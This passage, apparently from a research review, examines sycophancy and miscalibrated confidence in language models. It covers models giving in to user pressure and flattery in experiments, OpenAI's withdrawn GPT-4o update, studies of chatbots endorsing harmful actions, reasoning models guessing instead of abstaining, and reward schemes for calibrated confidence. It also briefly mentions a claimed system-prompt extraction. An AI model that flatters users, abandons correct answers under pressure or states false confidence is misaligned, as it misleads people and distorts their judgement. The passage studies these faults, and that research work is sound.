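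Kumaran and colleagues suggest that RLHF may have taught the models to defer to advice, but they tested no models without RLHF. They also point out that sycophancy alone doesn't explain the results. A sycophantic model should overreact to agreement as well as disagreement, and it should not stick to an answer just because it gave that answer. The advice also came from another language model rather than the user, so following it would not necessarily please the user.

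The pattern may not hold for all chat models. The researchers also tested a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which switched answers more often after advice that agreed with its first answer (47.2%) than after advice that contradicted it (33.7%). They concluded that the model could not follow advice in this setting and did not compare it with the ideal Bayesian.

### The user's opinion and a third person's

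Atwell and colleagues tested whether models respond differently to an opinion when it is the user's rather than a third person's. The models predicted how conversations would end, and judged whether actions were moral and whether behaviour was acceptable in a given country. The moral questions have no agreed right answer, so a benchmark that counts wrong answers could not use them.

The user's opinion had a larger effect than the third person's in all six models tested, but the difference varied greatly. The user's opinion multiplied the odds by an extra factor of 3.2 in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, 1.9 in the 3-billion-parameter version, 1.4 in Mistral and 1.2 in Phi-4. In GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the factor was below 1.1. A factor of 3.2 would move a model from 50% to 76%, while a factor of 1.1 would move it to about 52%.

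Unlike GPT-4o-mini, which seemed to treat opinions in general as evidence, the two Llama models barely responded to the third person's opinion. The figures depend on how the researchers asked. When they sampled five probability estimates for each question instead of asking once, the extra factor for the smallest Llama model fell from 3.2 to 1.4. Giving the user's opinion some extra weight could also be reasonable, because a user may know more about a situation than a stranger does.

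Atwell and colleagues also measured how far the models' probabilities were from the values that Bayes' rule required, given the models' other estimates. The typical error was about 30 percentage points before the user expressed an opinion and 31 points afterward, so most of the error did not come from the user's opinion.

The average change is small because larger changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. When a model had already moved too far towards an outcome and the user's opinion pushed it further, the error grew, by 10 points in GPT-4o-mini. When the model had not moved far enough, the push reduced the error by about the same amount. The first result follows from arithmetic, because raising an estimate that is already too high always increases its error, though Atwell and colleagues present it as support for their hypothesis. The second result could have turned out differently,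 because a strong push might have carried the estimate well past the right value.

### The same evidence under different kinds of pressure

In these experiments, the user's opinion came with little or no supporting text. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detailed evidence helps a model withstand a user who disputes it. The study used 770 claims from two official assessments of climate change in the United States. The experts who wrote the assessments had labelled their confidence in each claim as very high, high, medium or low. Nineteen tuned models with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters had to choose the experts' label.

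The models saw the claim alone, the claim and a summary of the evidence, those two and a list of research gaps, or all three and the experts' explanation of their confidence. For each amount of text, the user expressed no view, stated a belief, questioned the rating or reported that researchers disagreed with it. Whenever the user expressed a view, they argued for a label at the far end of the scale, so if the experts had high confidence, the user argued for low.

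Without pressure, more text usually improved accuracy. When the user cited other researchers, its effect depended on the model:

| Accuracy when the user cites researchers (%) | Claim only | With evidence | With research gaps | With experts' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7B | 4.3 | 38.1 | 35.8 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 7.4 | 26.6 | 29.2 | 56.5 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 26.9 | 16.6 | 11.7 | 47.3 |
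| Llama 3.1, 8B | 28.3 | 24.0 | 19.4 | 49.6 |

The evidence summary helped Mistral and Qwen2.5 resist the user, but made Gemma and Llama more likely to give in. Adding the research gaps made Gemma and Llama even more likely to do so. Koneru and colleagues suggest that a list of uncertainties makes it easier for a model to reinterpret the evidence in the user's favour.

The four columns differ in how well they test capitulation. A model that sees only the claim has to rely on memory, so a report that several researchers consider the evidence weak is a reason to lower its rating. A list of research gaps makes the user's report more plausible, so lowering the rating somewhat may be reasonable there too. The last column is the clearest test, because the experts' explanation used the same standard terms as the labels and so would normally contain the answer. The four models still chose the wrong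 label 41% to 53% of the time.

The model may have made some of these errors because it was following an instruction, not because its estimate changed. Every message that applied pressure ended with "Please rate it accordingly", which instructs the model to give the user's answer. The neutral message instead told the model to use only the text provided.

Other kinds of pressure affected the models differently. Given only the claim, Llama's accuracy fell from 31.8% to 28.3% when the user cited researchers, and to 14.7% when the user questioned the rating. Mistral's accuracy fell much further when the user cited researchers, from 52.9% to 4.3%.

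Larger models were not reliably better at resisting pressure from the user. When the user cited researchers and gave no evidence, the versions of Gemma with 1 and 4 billion parameters were never right, while the version with 0.27 billion was right 54.2% of the time, the same as without pressure. The smallest model may not have resisted the user, though, because the experts labelled 53.9% of the claims "high", and a model that gave nearly every claim this label would score about the same.

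Models also did not always become less certain when they gave in to the user. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 kept its probability concentrated on one label or two neighbouring ones in every condition. A DeepSeek reasoning model of the same size, also from the Qwen family, spread its probability more widely.

### How the user words a belief

The wording of a disagreement can indicate how much evidence the user has. For example, "I've heard that" suggests weaker evidence than a reference to an encyclopaedia. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) expressed each of 3,462 false claims in 19 ways, such as a guess, a command or a sarcastic remark. It tested 18 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and analysed the 16 with enough knowledge of the facts.

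After each false claim by the user, such as that London is the capital of France, the researchers asked the model whether London was the capital and, separately, whether Paris was. They counted the model as following the user only if it said yes to London and no to Paris. They used only facts that the model got right when nobody contradicted them.

Averaged over the models, the most persuasive wordings included commands ("Remember that..."), formal language, appeals to authority, emotional appeals and the tone people use with small children. Weakly worded claims, questions and reports of someone else's belief were among the least persuasive. Some of this is sensible, since a hesitant claim is weaker evidence than one with a source, but using a tone meant for small children adds no evidence.

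The persuasive wordings also include suppositions, such as "Suppose London is the capital of France". A model that then answers "London" may simply be accepting the premise, as the user asked.

*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that accept images, found a different order. A bare statement of the wrong answer produced sycophantic answers 58% of the time on average, compared with 45% for an appeal to authority and 40% for a claim that other people agreed. After a bare statement, the rate of sycophancy in the models' written reasoning ranged from 31% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview to 79% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Two benchmarks that each use a single, different wording may therefore rank the same models differently.

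### Whether preference training causes the errors

Kumaran, Koneru and their colleagues tested only finished models, as did Atwell and colleagues in their main experiments. Their results describe how chat models respond to disagreement but can't show which stage of training is responsible.

Du and colleagues compared base models with their tuned versions. In most cases the tuned version followed the user's false claims less often or about equally often, much like the small models that rejected short false statements in the experiments with contradictory texts. An exception was the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, whose tuned version followed the user 18 percentage points more often. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it can't isolate the effect of preference training.

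Two experiments isolate a stage of preference training, but both used preference pairs that researchers built for the experiment. Atwell and colleagues used DPO to train the smallest Llama model to prefer whichever of two probability estimates was closer to Bayes' rule. The extra effect of the user's opinion fell from a factor of 3.2 to 1.5. SFT on the model's most coherent estimates reduced it further, to 1.1, but made the model respond much more to a third person's opinion, which then multiplied the odds by 1.9.

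Yang and Yeung started from the tuned 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Their first training pairs rewarded the model for holding its answer under pressure alone and for switching when a source gave testimony. None of the pairs taught it to distinguish reliable from unreliable testimony. The researchers then varied how much weight the training gave to switching.

| Correct responses (%) | Kept its answer under bare pressure | Switched for a reliable source | Kept its answer against a coin-toss source |
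|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 16 | 67 | 52 |
| No weight on switching | 68 | 0 | 85 |
| Moderate weight on switching | 56 | 54 | 30 |
| Heavy weight on switching | 31 | 97 | 0 |
| New pairs with varied reliability | about 74 | 100 | 100 |

With no weight on switching, the model ignored even reliable sources. With a heavy weight, it accepted everything, even when it had information that the source was right only half the time. With an intermediate weight, it responded worse than the original model to both kinds of source. Preference training can therefore cause either error, depending on which answers are preferred in the training pairs.

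The last row shows a model trained on pairs in which the correct response depended on the source's reliability. It learned what the model trained on the first pairs had not. On a finer test that varied both the source's reliability and the strength of the evidence for the model's first answer, correct decisions rose from 64% to 84%. SFT on the same correct responses lowered the figure to 50%, so the contrast between preferred and rejected answers was essential in this case.

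The model still trusted sources' claims about their own reliability. When an independent audit gave one figure for a source's reliability and the source claimed another, the trained model made the choice that fitted the audit only 25% of the time, down from 46% before training. A user who exaggerated a source's reliability could therefore mislead the model more easily than before.

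## Observations of chatbots in public use

In the experiments on disagreement, researchers wrote the user's side of the conversation. Real users also judge a chatbot's answers, and developers can use those judgements in training. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because it flattered users.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

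OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A model can do all of this without saying anything false, so a test like SycEval, which counts abandoned correct answers, could have missed it. On Sunday night, 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model.

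OpenAI trains its chat models with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning that combines several reward signals. These include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published guidelines (the Model Spec), and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

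A calculation shows how that could happen, using invented numbers because OpenAI published none. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 0.5 higher. If training gives the two signals equal weight, the flattering answer leads by 0.1. For a model that starts out flattering the user 40% of the time, with a β of 2 in the formula for RLHF, training on the main signal alone would lower that rate to 27%. Training on both signals would raise it to 45%, although the main signal has not changed.

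Thumbs ratings also differ from paid raters' comparisons because the person giving the rating is the one whose opinion or conduct the answer is about. The April update is consistent with Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that such ratings produce a more sycophantic reward, but does not prove it.

OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good. The company ran its usual test sets, then an A/B test that tracked ratings and usage among a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which no pre-release test measured. OpenAI released the model because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also used to build the new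 reward. If users' ratings favour flattery, a model trained on them becomes more flattering, and the same ratings then make the change look like an improvement.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when it can't measure them precisely. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its checks, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Its first post on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let them choose between several default personalities. Neither post includes data on whether the changes worked.

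### How far one company's account can go

The flattery appeared with the update, and OpenAI reports that the restored version was more balanced. This is good evidence that the update as a whole caused the problem, but much weaker evidence that the thumbs signal did, because the update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed. To isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, the company would have to train the same model without it and compare the two, and it reported no such experiment. It also gave no sycophancy score for either version, so outsiders can't tell how large the change was.

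The system prompt is another possible explanation for the flattery. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt used with the update. He compared it with the prompt in use after the withdrawal and found differences that could have caused the flattery. But OpenAI had rewritten the prompt on the Sunday night to reduce the flattery, so the two would have differed even if the original had not caused it. The rewrite suggests that OpenAI expected instructions alone to change how sycophantic the model was.

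OpenAI is also describing its own mistake, using records that nobody else can inspect. Its admission that it overrode its testers is fairly credible because it is embarrassing, but that reason does not extend to its technical diagnosis. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune that the behaviour clearly went against the Model Spec, in which OpenAI instructs its models not to be sycophantic. If he is right, training rewarded behaviour that its designers had said they did not want, whichever signal caused it.

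### How often chatbots take the user's side

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew was an extreme case, but ordinary chatbots also tend to side with their users. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested 11 models on questions about personal life. Four were proprietary (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash), and seven were open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. The version of GPT-4o was from November 2024, before the withdrawn update.

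The researchers used three sets of prompts:

- 3,027 requests for advice, each with a human reply from a professional columnist or a highly rated Reddit comment.
- 2,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and the community decided that they had.
- 6,560 statements about actions that could harm the user or someone else, such as lying about having posted some documents.

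For the first and third sets, GPT-4o judged whether each reply explicitly approved of what the user had done or planned to do. The main measure, the action endorsement rate, is the share of approving replies among those that took a clear position.

On the requests for advice, the models affirmed users' actions 87% of the time on average, compared with 39% for humans. The models' rates ranged from 77% to 94%, according to counts that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave in a preprint with the same title as the *Science* paper. The gap is therefore about 48 percentage points, the number in the body of the *Science* paper, and the models were about 2.2 times as likely as people to approve. The paper's abstract, however, says the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", which Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* repeated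 as "49 percent more likely than a human". That wording would put the models' rate at about 58%. The Decoder correctly described the results as 38 to 55 percentage points above the human rate.

Those rates cover a minority of the replies, because between 57% and 86% of each model's answers took no clear position. The counts in the preprint also allow a comparison that includes every reply:

| Replies to requests for advice (%) | Approved | Disapproved | No clear position |
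|---|---|---|---|
| Human advisers | 12 | 19 | 68 |
| All 11 models together | 25 | 3 | 72 |

The models approved about twice as often as people did and disapproved one-sixth as often. Much of the sycophancy therefore consists of omitted criticism, which a search for flattering words would not detect. The human replies may be harsher than the advice most people get from friends, since readers who vote on strangers' problems may reward bluntness.

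In another widely quoted result, the models sided with the user in 51% of the Reddit posts in which the community had not. In one post, a user had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree because the park had no bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up commendable. But the models had to choose between two verdicts, so random guessing would also have produced a verdict for the user half the time. When the models could answer freely, the rate was 56%. The human rate was 0% because the researchers picked only posts that the community had condemned. To distinguish a bias towards the user from poor moral judgement, one would also need to know how often the models condemned users whom the community had cleared.

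The models endorsed the harmful actions 47% of the time on average, but their rates differed much more than on ordinary advice. The rate was 22% for Qwen2.5, 25% for Gemini, 29% for Claude, 67% for GPT-4o and 71% for DeepSeek. GPT-5's rate of 57% is based on only 502 of its 6,421 replies, because it took no clear position in the rest. A model that approves of users in everyday matters evidently doesn't always approve of harmful conduct at the same rate, so developers' choices may matter here. There was no human comparison for this set.

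### What agreement does to the user

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes that Reddit users had judged against the poster. In one dispute, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife has had a miscarriage. Participants read a reply that either took the poster's side or said the poster was in the wrong. In the third experiment, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

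The table gives the estimated effect of the agreeable version compared with the critical one. Trust was measured on a scale from 0 to 7 and everything else from 1 to 7.

| Effect of the agreeable version | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, stated source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
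| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People whose adviser agreed with them were more certain that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends, yet they rated the adviser more highly. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one.

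Changing the tone did not remove the effect. In the first experiment, half the replies were warm and informal and half were neutral and machine-like, but the tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict. Believing that a human rather than an AI system had written the reply also made no significant difference, although people trusted the supposed human more. Removing the compliments but keeping the verdict would therefore probably not help users much. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training a model to sound warm makes it less accurate, which is compatible with this result because their experiment changed what the model said as well as its tone.

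The experiments are weaker evidence that agreement distorts judgement than the paper's wording suggests. They had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The table therefore compares people who were told they were right with people who were told they were wrong, and some of the difference may come from the criticism. In the two experiments with imagined conflicts, the Reddit verdict serves as a standard for judging the answers, and agreement moved people away from it. The live chat had no such standard. The researchers chose conflicts in which either side might have had a point, and the critical chatbot told every participant they were wrong, so some who left feeling guilty may have had nothing to apologise for.

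Participants may also have had trouble recognising the bias. Stanford University (2026) reported that they described both versions as objective at the same rate, and concluded that users could not tell when an AI system was being too agreeable. In the preprint, 7% of participants in the agreeable condition and 8% in the critical one mentioned objectivity or fairness in their written impressions. Over 90% of each group didn't raise the subject, so the similar rates are weak evidence of what most participants noticed. Dan Jurafsky, the paper's senior author, said that users know models flatter them, but don't know that the flattery makes them more self-centred and morally dogmatic.

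The quality ratings are the most useful result for understanding what preference training rewards. Unlike Sharma and colleagues' crowd-workers, people in the live chat were rating responses to their own views, and they preferred agreement. This could explain why OpenAI's A/B test gave no warning. However, the preference may be weaker in real training data, where the alternative to an agreeable answer seldom comes from a chatbot told to find fault.

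### Whether chatbots decline to answer

A chatbot can avoid giving an unwelcome response by agreeing with the user or by answering a question that has no good answer. To measure the second habit, a benchmark has to count right, wrong and withheld answers separately. Suppose one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 60 right, while another gets 55 right and 10 wrong and declines the other 35. The first model has higher ordinary accuracy, 60% to 55%, but the second is right on about 85% of the questions it answers. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones puts the second model ahead, 45 points to 20.

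*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of separate scoring to 20 models, using 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some had no known answer, rested on a false premise or concerned events after the model's training. Others were subjective, unclear or missing a necessary fact. For example, a question about how much of a drug to give a dog includes the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. The researchers made ordinary mathematics problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question.

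A small language model judged whether each reply abstained, and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The researchers counted caveats and requests for missing details as abstention, along with "I don't know". Their main score was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the tested model abstained. A model could get perfect recall by never answering, so they also measured precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. Precision was generally high, so the models' usual fault was answering too readily rather than abstaining too often.

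Recall varied from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. GPT-4o and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did best on average, but no model led on every dataset. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had about the same average recall. More accurate models didn't reliably have higher recall, and on questions about recent events they abstained less.

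These scores are for models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which their developers have since replaced. They are a baseline for later models rather than current results. Most of the questions test whether a model notices a defect in the question. A chatbot could pass, for example by asking for the dog's weight, and still invent facts such as the year an obscure bridge opened.

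Developers' own measurements fill few of these gaps. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports they checked. In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to decide whether to release a model. When developers publish scores from such tests, they choose the questions, the judge and the version of the model themselves.

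### Reasoning training and abstention

Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason step by step made them less likely to abstain when a question lacked a necessary fact. They compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary chat models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, the focus of such training. Letting the models reason for longer made them more accurate on answerable questions but generally made them abstain even less.

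The models often invented the missing information, and some gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models had internal information about whether a problem could be solved but failed to act on it by abstaining. Similarly, in the calibration studies, tuned models often kept information about their own reliability that their answers did not show. Kirichenko and colleagues increased abstention with a carefully written system prompt, which also suggests that the models already had some ability to recognize when to abstain, though the researchers doubt that a prompt can fix the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty.

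The 24% figure can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. A distilled model such as DeepSeek's learns by imitating a larger model's output, so even if it was never rewarded for guessing, it may have copied a tendency to answer rather than abstain.

### Why the responsible stage is hard to find

Nearly all observations of public chatbots can show that a chatbot behaves in a certain way and that users like it, but not which stage of training is responsible. OpenAI has described its reward signals in general terms but has not published how it weights them, the feedback behind them or the versions of GPT-4o from before and after each stage. Cheng and colleagues tested only finished models, so the high rates of approval they found could come from the examples used in SFT, from preference training or from text written by older chatbots. They also reached the models through developers'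 interfaces or ran them on their own machine, whereas a consumer app can add its own system prompt and memory.

Tülu 3 is an exception because its intermediate versions are public. Kirichenko and colleagues compared them with the base model. Post-training as a whole made the model more accurate and more willing to abstain, though it brought little improvement on questions with missing context. But the last stage, RLVR, reduced abstention. This drop is consistent with the theory that pass-or-fail scoring teaches models to guess.

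## Trials of rewards that pay for accurate confidence

Pass-or-fail rewards give models an incentive to guess. Several research teams have tried to counter this by making the model state its confidence and basing part of the reward on that number. A model that states 95% confidence in a guess then loses reward if the guess is wrong.

### Why the Brier score works as a reward

The scheme works only if a model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Call that chance p and the stated confidence q. The Brier score gives a penalty of (1 − q)² for a right answer and q² for a wrong one, so the expected penalty is

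p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term on the right doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only when q equals p. If a model has a 70% chance of being right about when a bridge opened, its average penalty is 0.21 if it claims 70%, 0.25 if it claims 50% or 90%, and 0.30 if it claims 100%. Subtracting this penalty from the reward therefore makes the average reward highest when the model states the true probability.

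The penalty would be a bad reward on its own, because a model could avoid it entirely by giving answers that are sure to be wrong and claiming 0% confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the penalty alone, starting from a version that answered 63% of test questions correctly. It soon gave only empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated with 0% accuracy.

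### Adding the Brier score to a pass-or-fail reward

The method that Damani and colleagues propose, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), keeps the point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier penalty. The model writes four labelled parts: its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. Apart from a bonus for following this format, the reward is

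1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer, and −q² for a wrong one.

A right answer at full confidence earns 1 and a wrong one at full confidence loses 1. At zero confidence, both earn nothing.

A theorem in the paper shows that, whatever answer the model gives, its expected reward is highest when it states the true chance, p, that the answer is right. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p), or p², so the model does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. In the bridge example, answering 1932 at 70% confidence gives an average reward of 0.49, answering 1934 at 30% gives 0.09, and answering nonsense at 0% gives 0.

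The second property depends on how many points a right answer earns. With half a point, the expected reward would be p² − p/2, which is negative when p is below 50%, so a model less than half sure would do better to answer nonsense. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, has the same problem at any fixed number of points, because its penalty has no upper limit. With one point, a model less than about 65% sure would do best to answer wrongly on purpose.

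Damani and colleagues checked this in a prediction game with five options, in which the model could also give an invalid answer. When trained with the Brier score, the model made real predictions and got 34.4% of them right. When trained with the logarithmic score, it learned to give the invalid answer nearly every time. It didn't do this on ordinary questions, though it was slightly less accurate there than the model trained with the Brier score.

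The theorem describes the best possible behaviour and assumes that the model can work out its chance of being right. It doesn't guarantee that training will produce this behaviour, or that the model's estimates will stay accurate on new kinds of question.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

For the main experiment, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5 on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They trained a second set of models on 15,000 mathematics problems. In the table, "familiar" results come from tests like the training data, and "unfamiliar" results are averages over five or six other question sets.

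| | Accuracy, familiar | ECE, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: ordinary RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: base model | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics: ordinary RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

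Models trained with RLCR were about as accurate as those trained with ordinary RLVR on familiar questions, and much better calibrated on both familiar and unfamiliar ones. Their confidence also better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC. After ordinary RLVR on HotpotQA, the AUROC was 50%, no better than chance. After RLCR, it was 69% on familiar questions and 68% on unfamiliar ones.

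MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, an article from the researchers' university, reports that RLCR cut calibration error by up to 90% without losing accuracy. The 90% reduction was on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar questions, calibration error fell by about half, and the mathematics version of RLCR was 1.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary RLVR.

The averages also hide large errors on individual datasets. The HotpotQA version of RLCR was right on 12% of the obscure factual questions in SimpleQA, with an ECE of 0.34, and on 91% of the questions in CommonsenseQA, with an ECE of 0.30. If the errors within each dataset ran mostly in one direction, the model's average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA, a difference of only 15 points when accuracy differed by 79. Ordinary RLVR had an ECE of only 0.09 on CommonsenseQA, but this was luck, because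 it stated 85% to 100% confidence on everything and these questions were easy.

The reward mattered more than the written analysis. When the researchers told the ordinary RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Results varied between starting models. For OLMo 2, ECE on HotpotQA was 0.38 with ordinary RLVR and 0.09 with RLCR. The gap was smaller for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, at 0.36 with ordinary RLVR and 0.23 with RLCR.

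A developer could instead leave the RLVR model unchanged and train a second model to predict when the first is right. This worked nearly as well in some respects, with an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on unfamiliar questions. But it requires running two large models, and its AUROC on unfamiliar questions was only 58%.

### Whether to separate the two rewards

Ma and colleagues found that RLCR does reduce accuracy. On five sets of mathematics problems, Qwen3 averaged 60.4% when trained with ordinary RLVR and 56.5% when trained with RLCR.

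They explain this as a conflict between the two aims. A model's more confident answers tend to be right more often, so training for accuracy makes confident answers more common. If the model is already overconfident, training for calibration has to reduce its average confidence, which it can do partly by making those same answers less common. The paper proves that, under these conditions, the update that most improves accuracy and the one that most improves calibration point in partly opposite directions.

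This proof is a weaker objection to RLCR than it seems, because it holds accuracy fixed when working out how to improve calibration. In an overconfident model, higher accuracy also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. If accuracy rises from 50% to 60% while average confidence rises from 90% to 92%, the gap shrinks from 40 points to 32. The model can also state lower confidence without changing its answer. The proof is compatible with the theorem of Damani and colleagues, which concerns the best final behaviour, not the steps that lead to it.

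RLCR may also lose accuracy because of its reward formula, under which a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. At 10% confidence the gap is only 0.2, compared with 1 under ordinary RLVR, so the model has little incentive to improve on problems it expects to fail. Neither team tested this explanation, but it fits where the losses occurred. On AIME 2024, one of the two hardest sets, RLCR scored 32.8% and ordinary RLVR scored 42.5%, while on the easier MATH-500 they scored 90.2% and 90.4%.

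Part of the loss may also come from asking the model to state its confidence. When the researchers asked the ordinary RLVR model to do this, its average accuracy dropped from 60.4% to 57.4%, less than a percentage point above RLCR's. RLCR did worse than that version of RLVR on the two AIME sets but better on the other three. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

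Ma and colleagues propose an alternative, decoupled calibration policy optimisation (DCPO), which trains the reasoning and answer only on correctness and the stated confidence only on a separate confidence reward. The model attempts each problem eight times. For each attempt, the target confidence is halfway between the result of that attempt (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of all eight attempts that were right. The penalty is the distance between the stated confidence and this target. If the model solves a problem in six of eight attempts, the target is 0.875 for each right attempt and 0.375 for each wrong one.

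Averaging over attempts makes the training signal less noisy, but the penalty is not a proper scoring rule. If the model can't tell which of its attempts at this problem are right, it earns the most reward by stating 87.5% confidence every time, although it is right only 75% of the time. The paper's proof that stated confidence will match accuracy assumes a proper scoring rule, so it doesn't apply to the reward used in the experiments.

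DCPO still averaged 60.8% accuracy, slightly above ordinary RLVR. Its ECE was 0.128, compared with 0.139 for RLCR and 0.372 for the ordinary RLVR model's stated confidence. On LiveCodeBench v5, a set of programming problems, ordinary RLVR solved 32.0%, DCPO 31.4% and RLCR 26.7%. The ECE there was 0.22 for DCPO and 0.23 for RLCR. The pattern was similar in a larger Qwen3 model and in Llama 3.1. Separating the rewards seems mainly to protect accuracy, with only a small further gain in calibration.

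Damani and colleagues had tried another kind of separation, taking a finished RLVR model and training only its analysis and confidence. Accuracy held at 62.0%, but the ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR, and the AUROC was only 53%. Teaching a model to state its confidence may work better while it is still learning to answer, as in DCPO, than afterwards.

### When no program can check the answer

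RLCR and DCPO both need questions with known answers. The main objection to this approach is that most conversations don't involve such questions. A program can check when a bridge was built, but it can't check advice about a quarrel or judge the quality of a letter.

Leng and colleagues offer two methods that use ordinary preference data instead. Both are designed to counteract reward models' bias towards answers that state high confidence. They modify the form of RLHF that uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

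The first method, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. The researchers took pairs of preferred and rejected answers and made two copies of each answer, one with a high confidence score and one with a low one. They trained the reward model to favour the high score on preferred answers and the low score on rejected ones. Before this training, a reward model based on Llama 3 favoured the high score on 97% of preferred answers and 94% of rejected ones. Afterwards the figures were 64% and 38%. The model remained about as good at telling preferred answers from rejected ones when neither included a confidence score.

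The second method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model as it is and changes how training uses its scores. It removes the stated confidence, scores the bare answer, and compares the result with a running average of recent scores. The final reward is

score + 2 × (score − running average) × (confidence − 0.5).

Suppose the running average is 1. An answer that scores 1.5 gets a reward of 1.9 if its stated confidence is 90% and 1.1 if it is 10%. An answer that scores 0.5 gets 0.1 at 90% confidence and 0.9 at 10%. Higher confidence therefore raises the reward for answers that score above the running average and lowers it for those that score below.

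The researchers tested both methods on six sets of questions, covering mathematics, science, common sense, misconceptions, counting and professional knowledge. The table shows average results for models that reasoned before answering. The third row is a control. As in PPO-M and PPO-C, a quarter of its single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score, but the original reward model scored the responses.

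| | ECE, Llama 3 8B | Accuracy, Llama 3 8B | ECE, Mistral 7B | Accuracy, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 0.35 | 58% | 0.34 | 62% |
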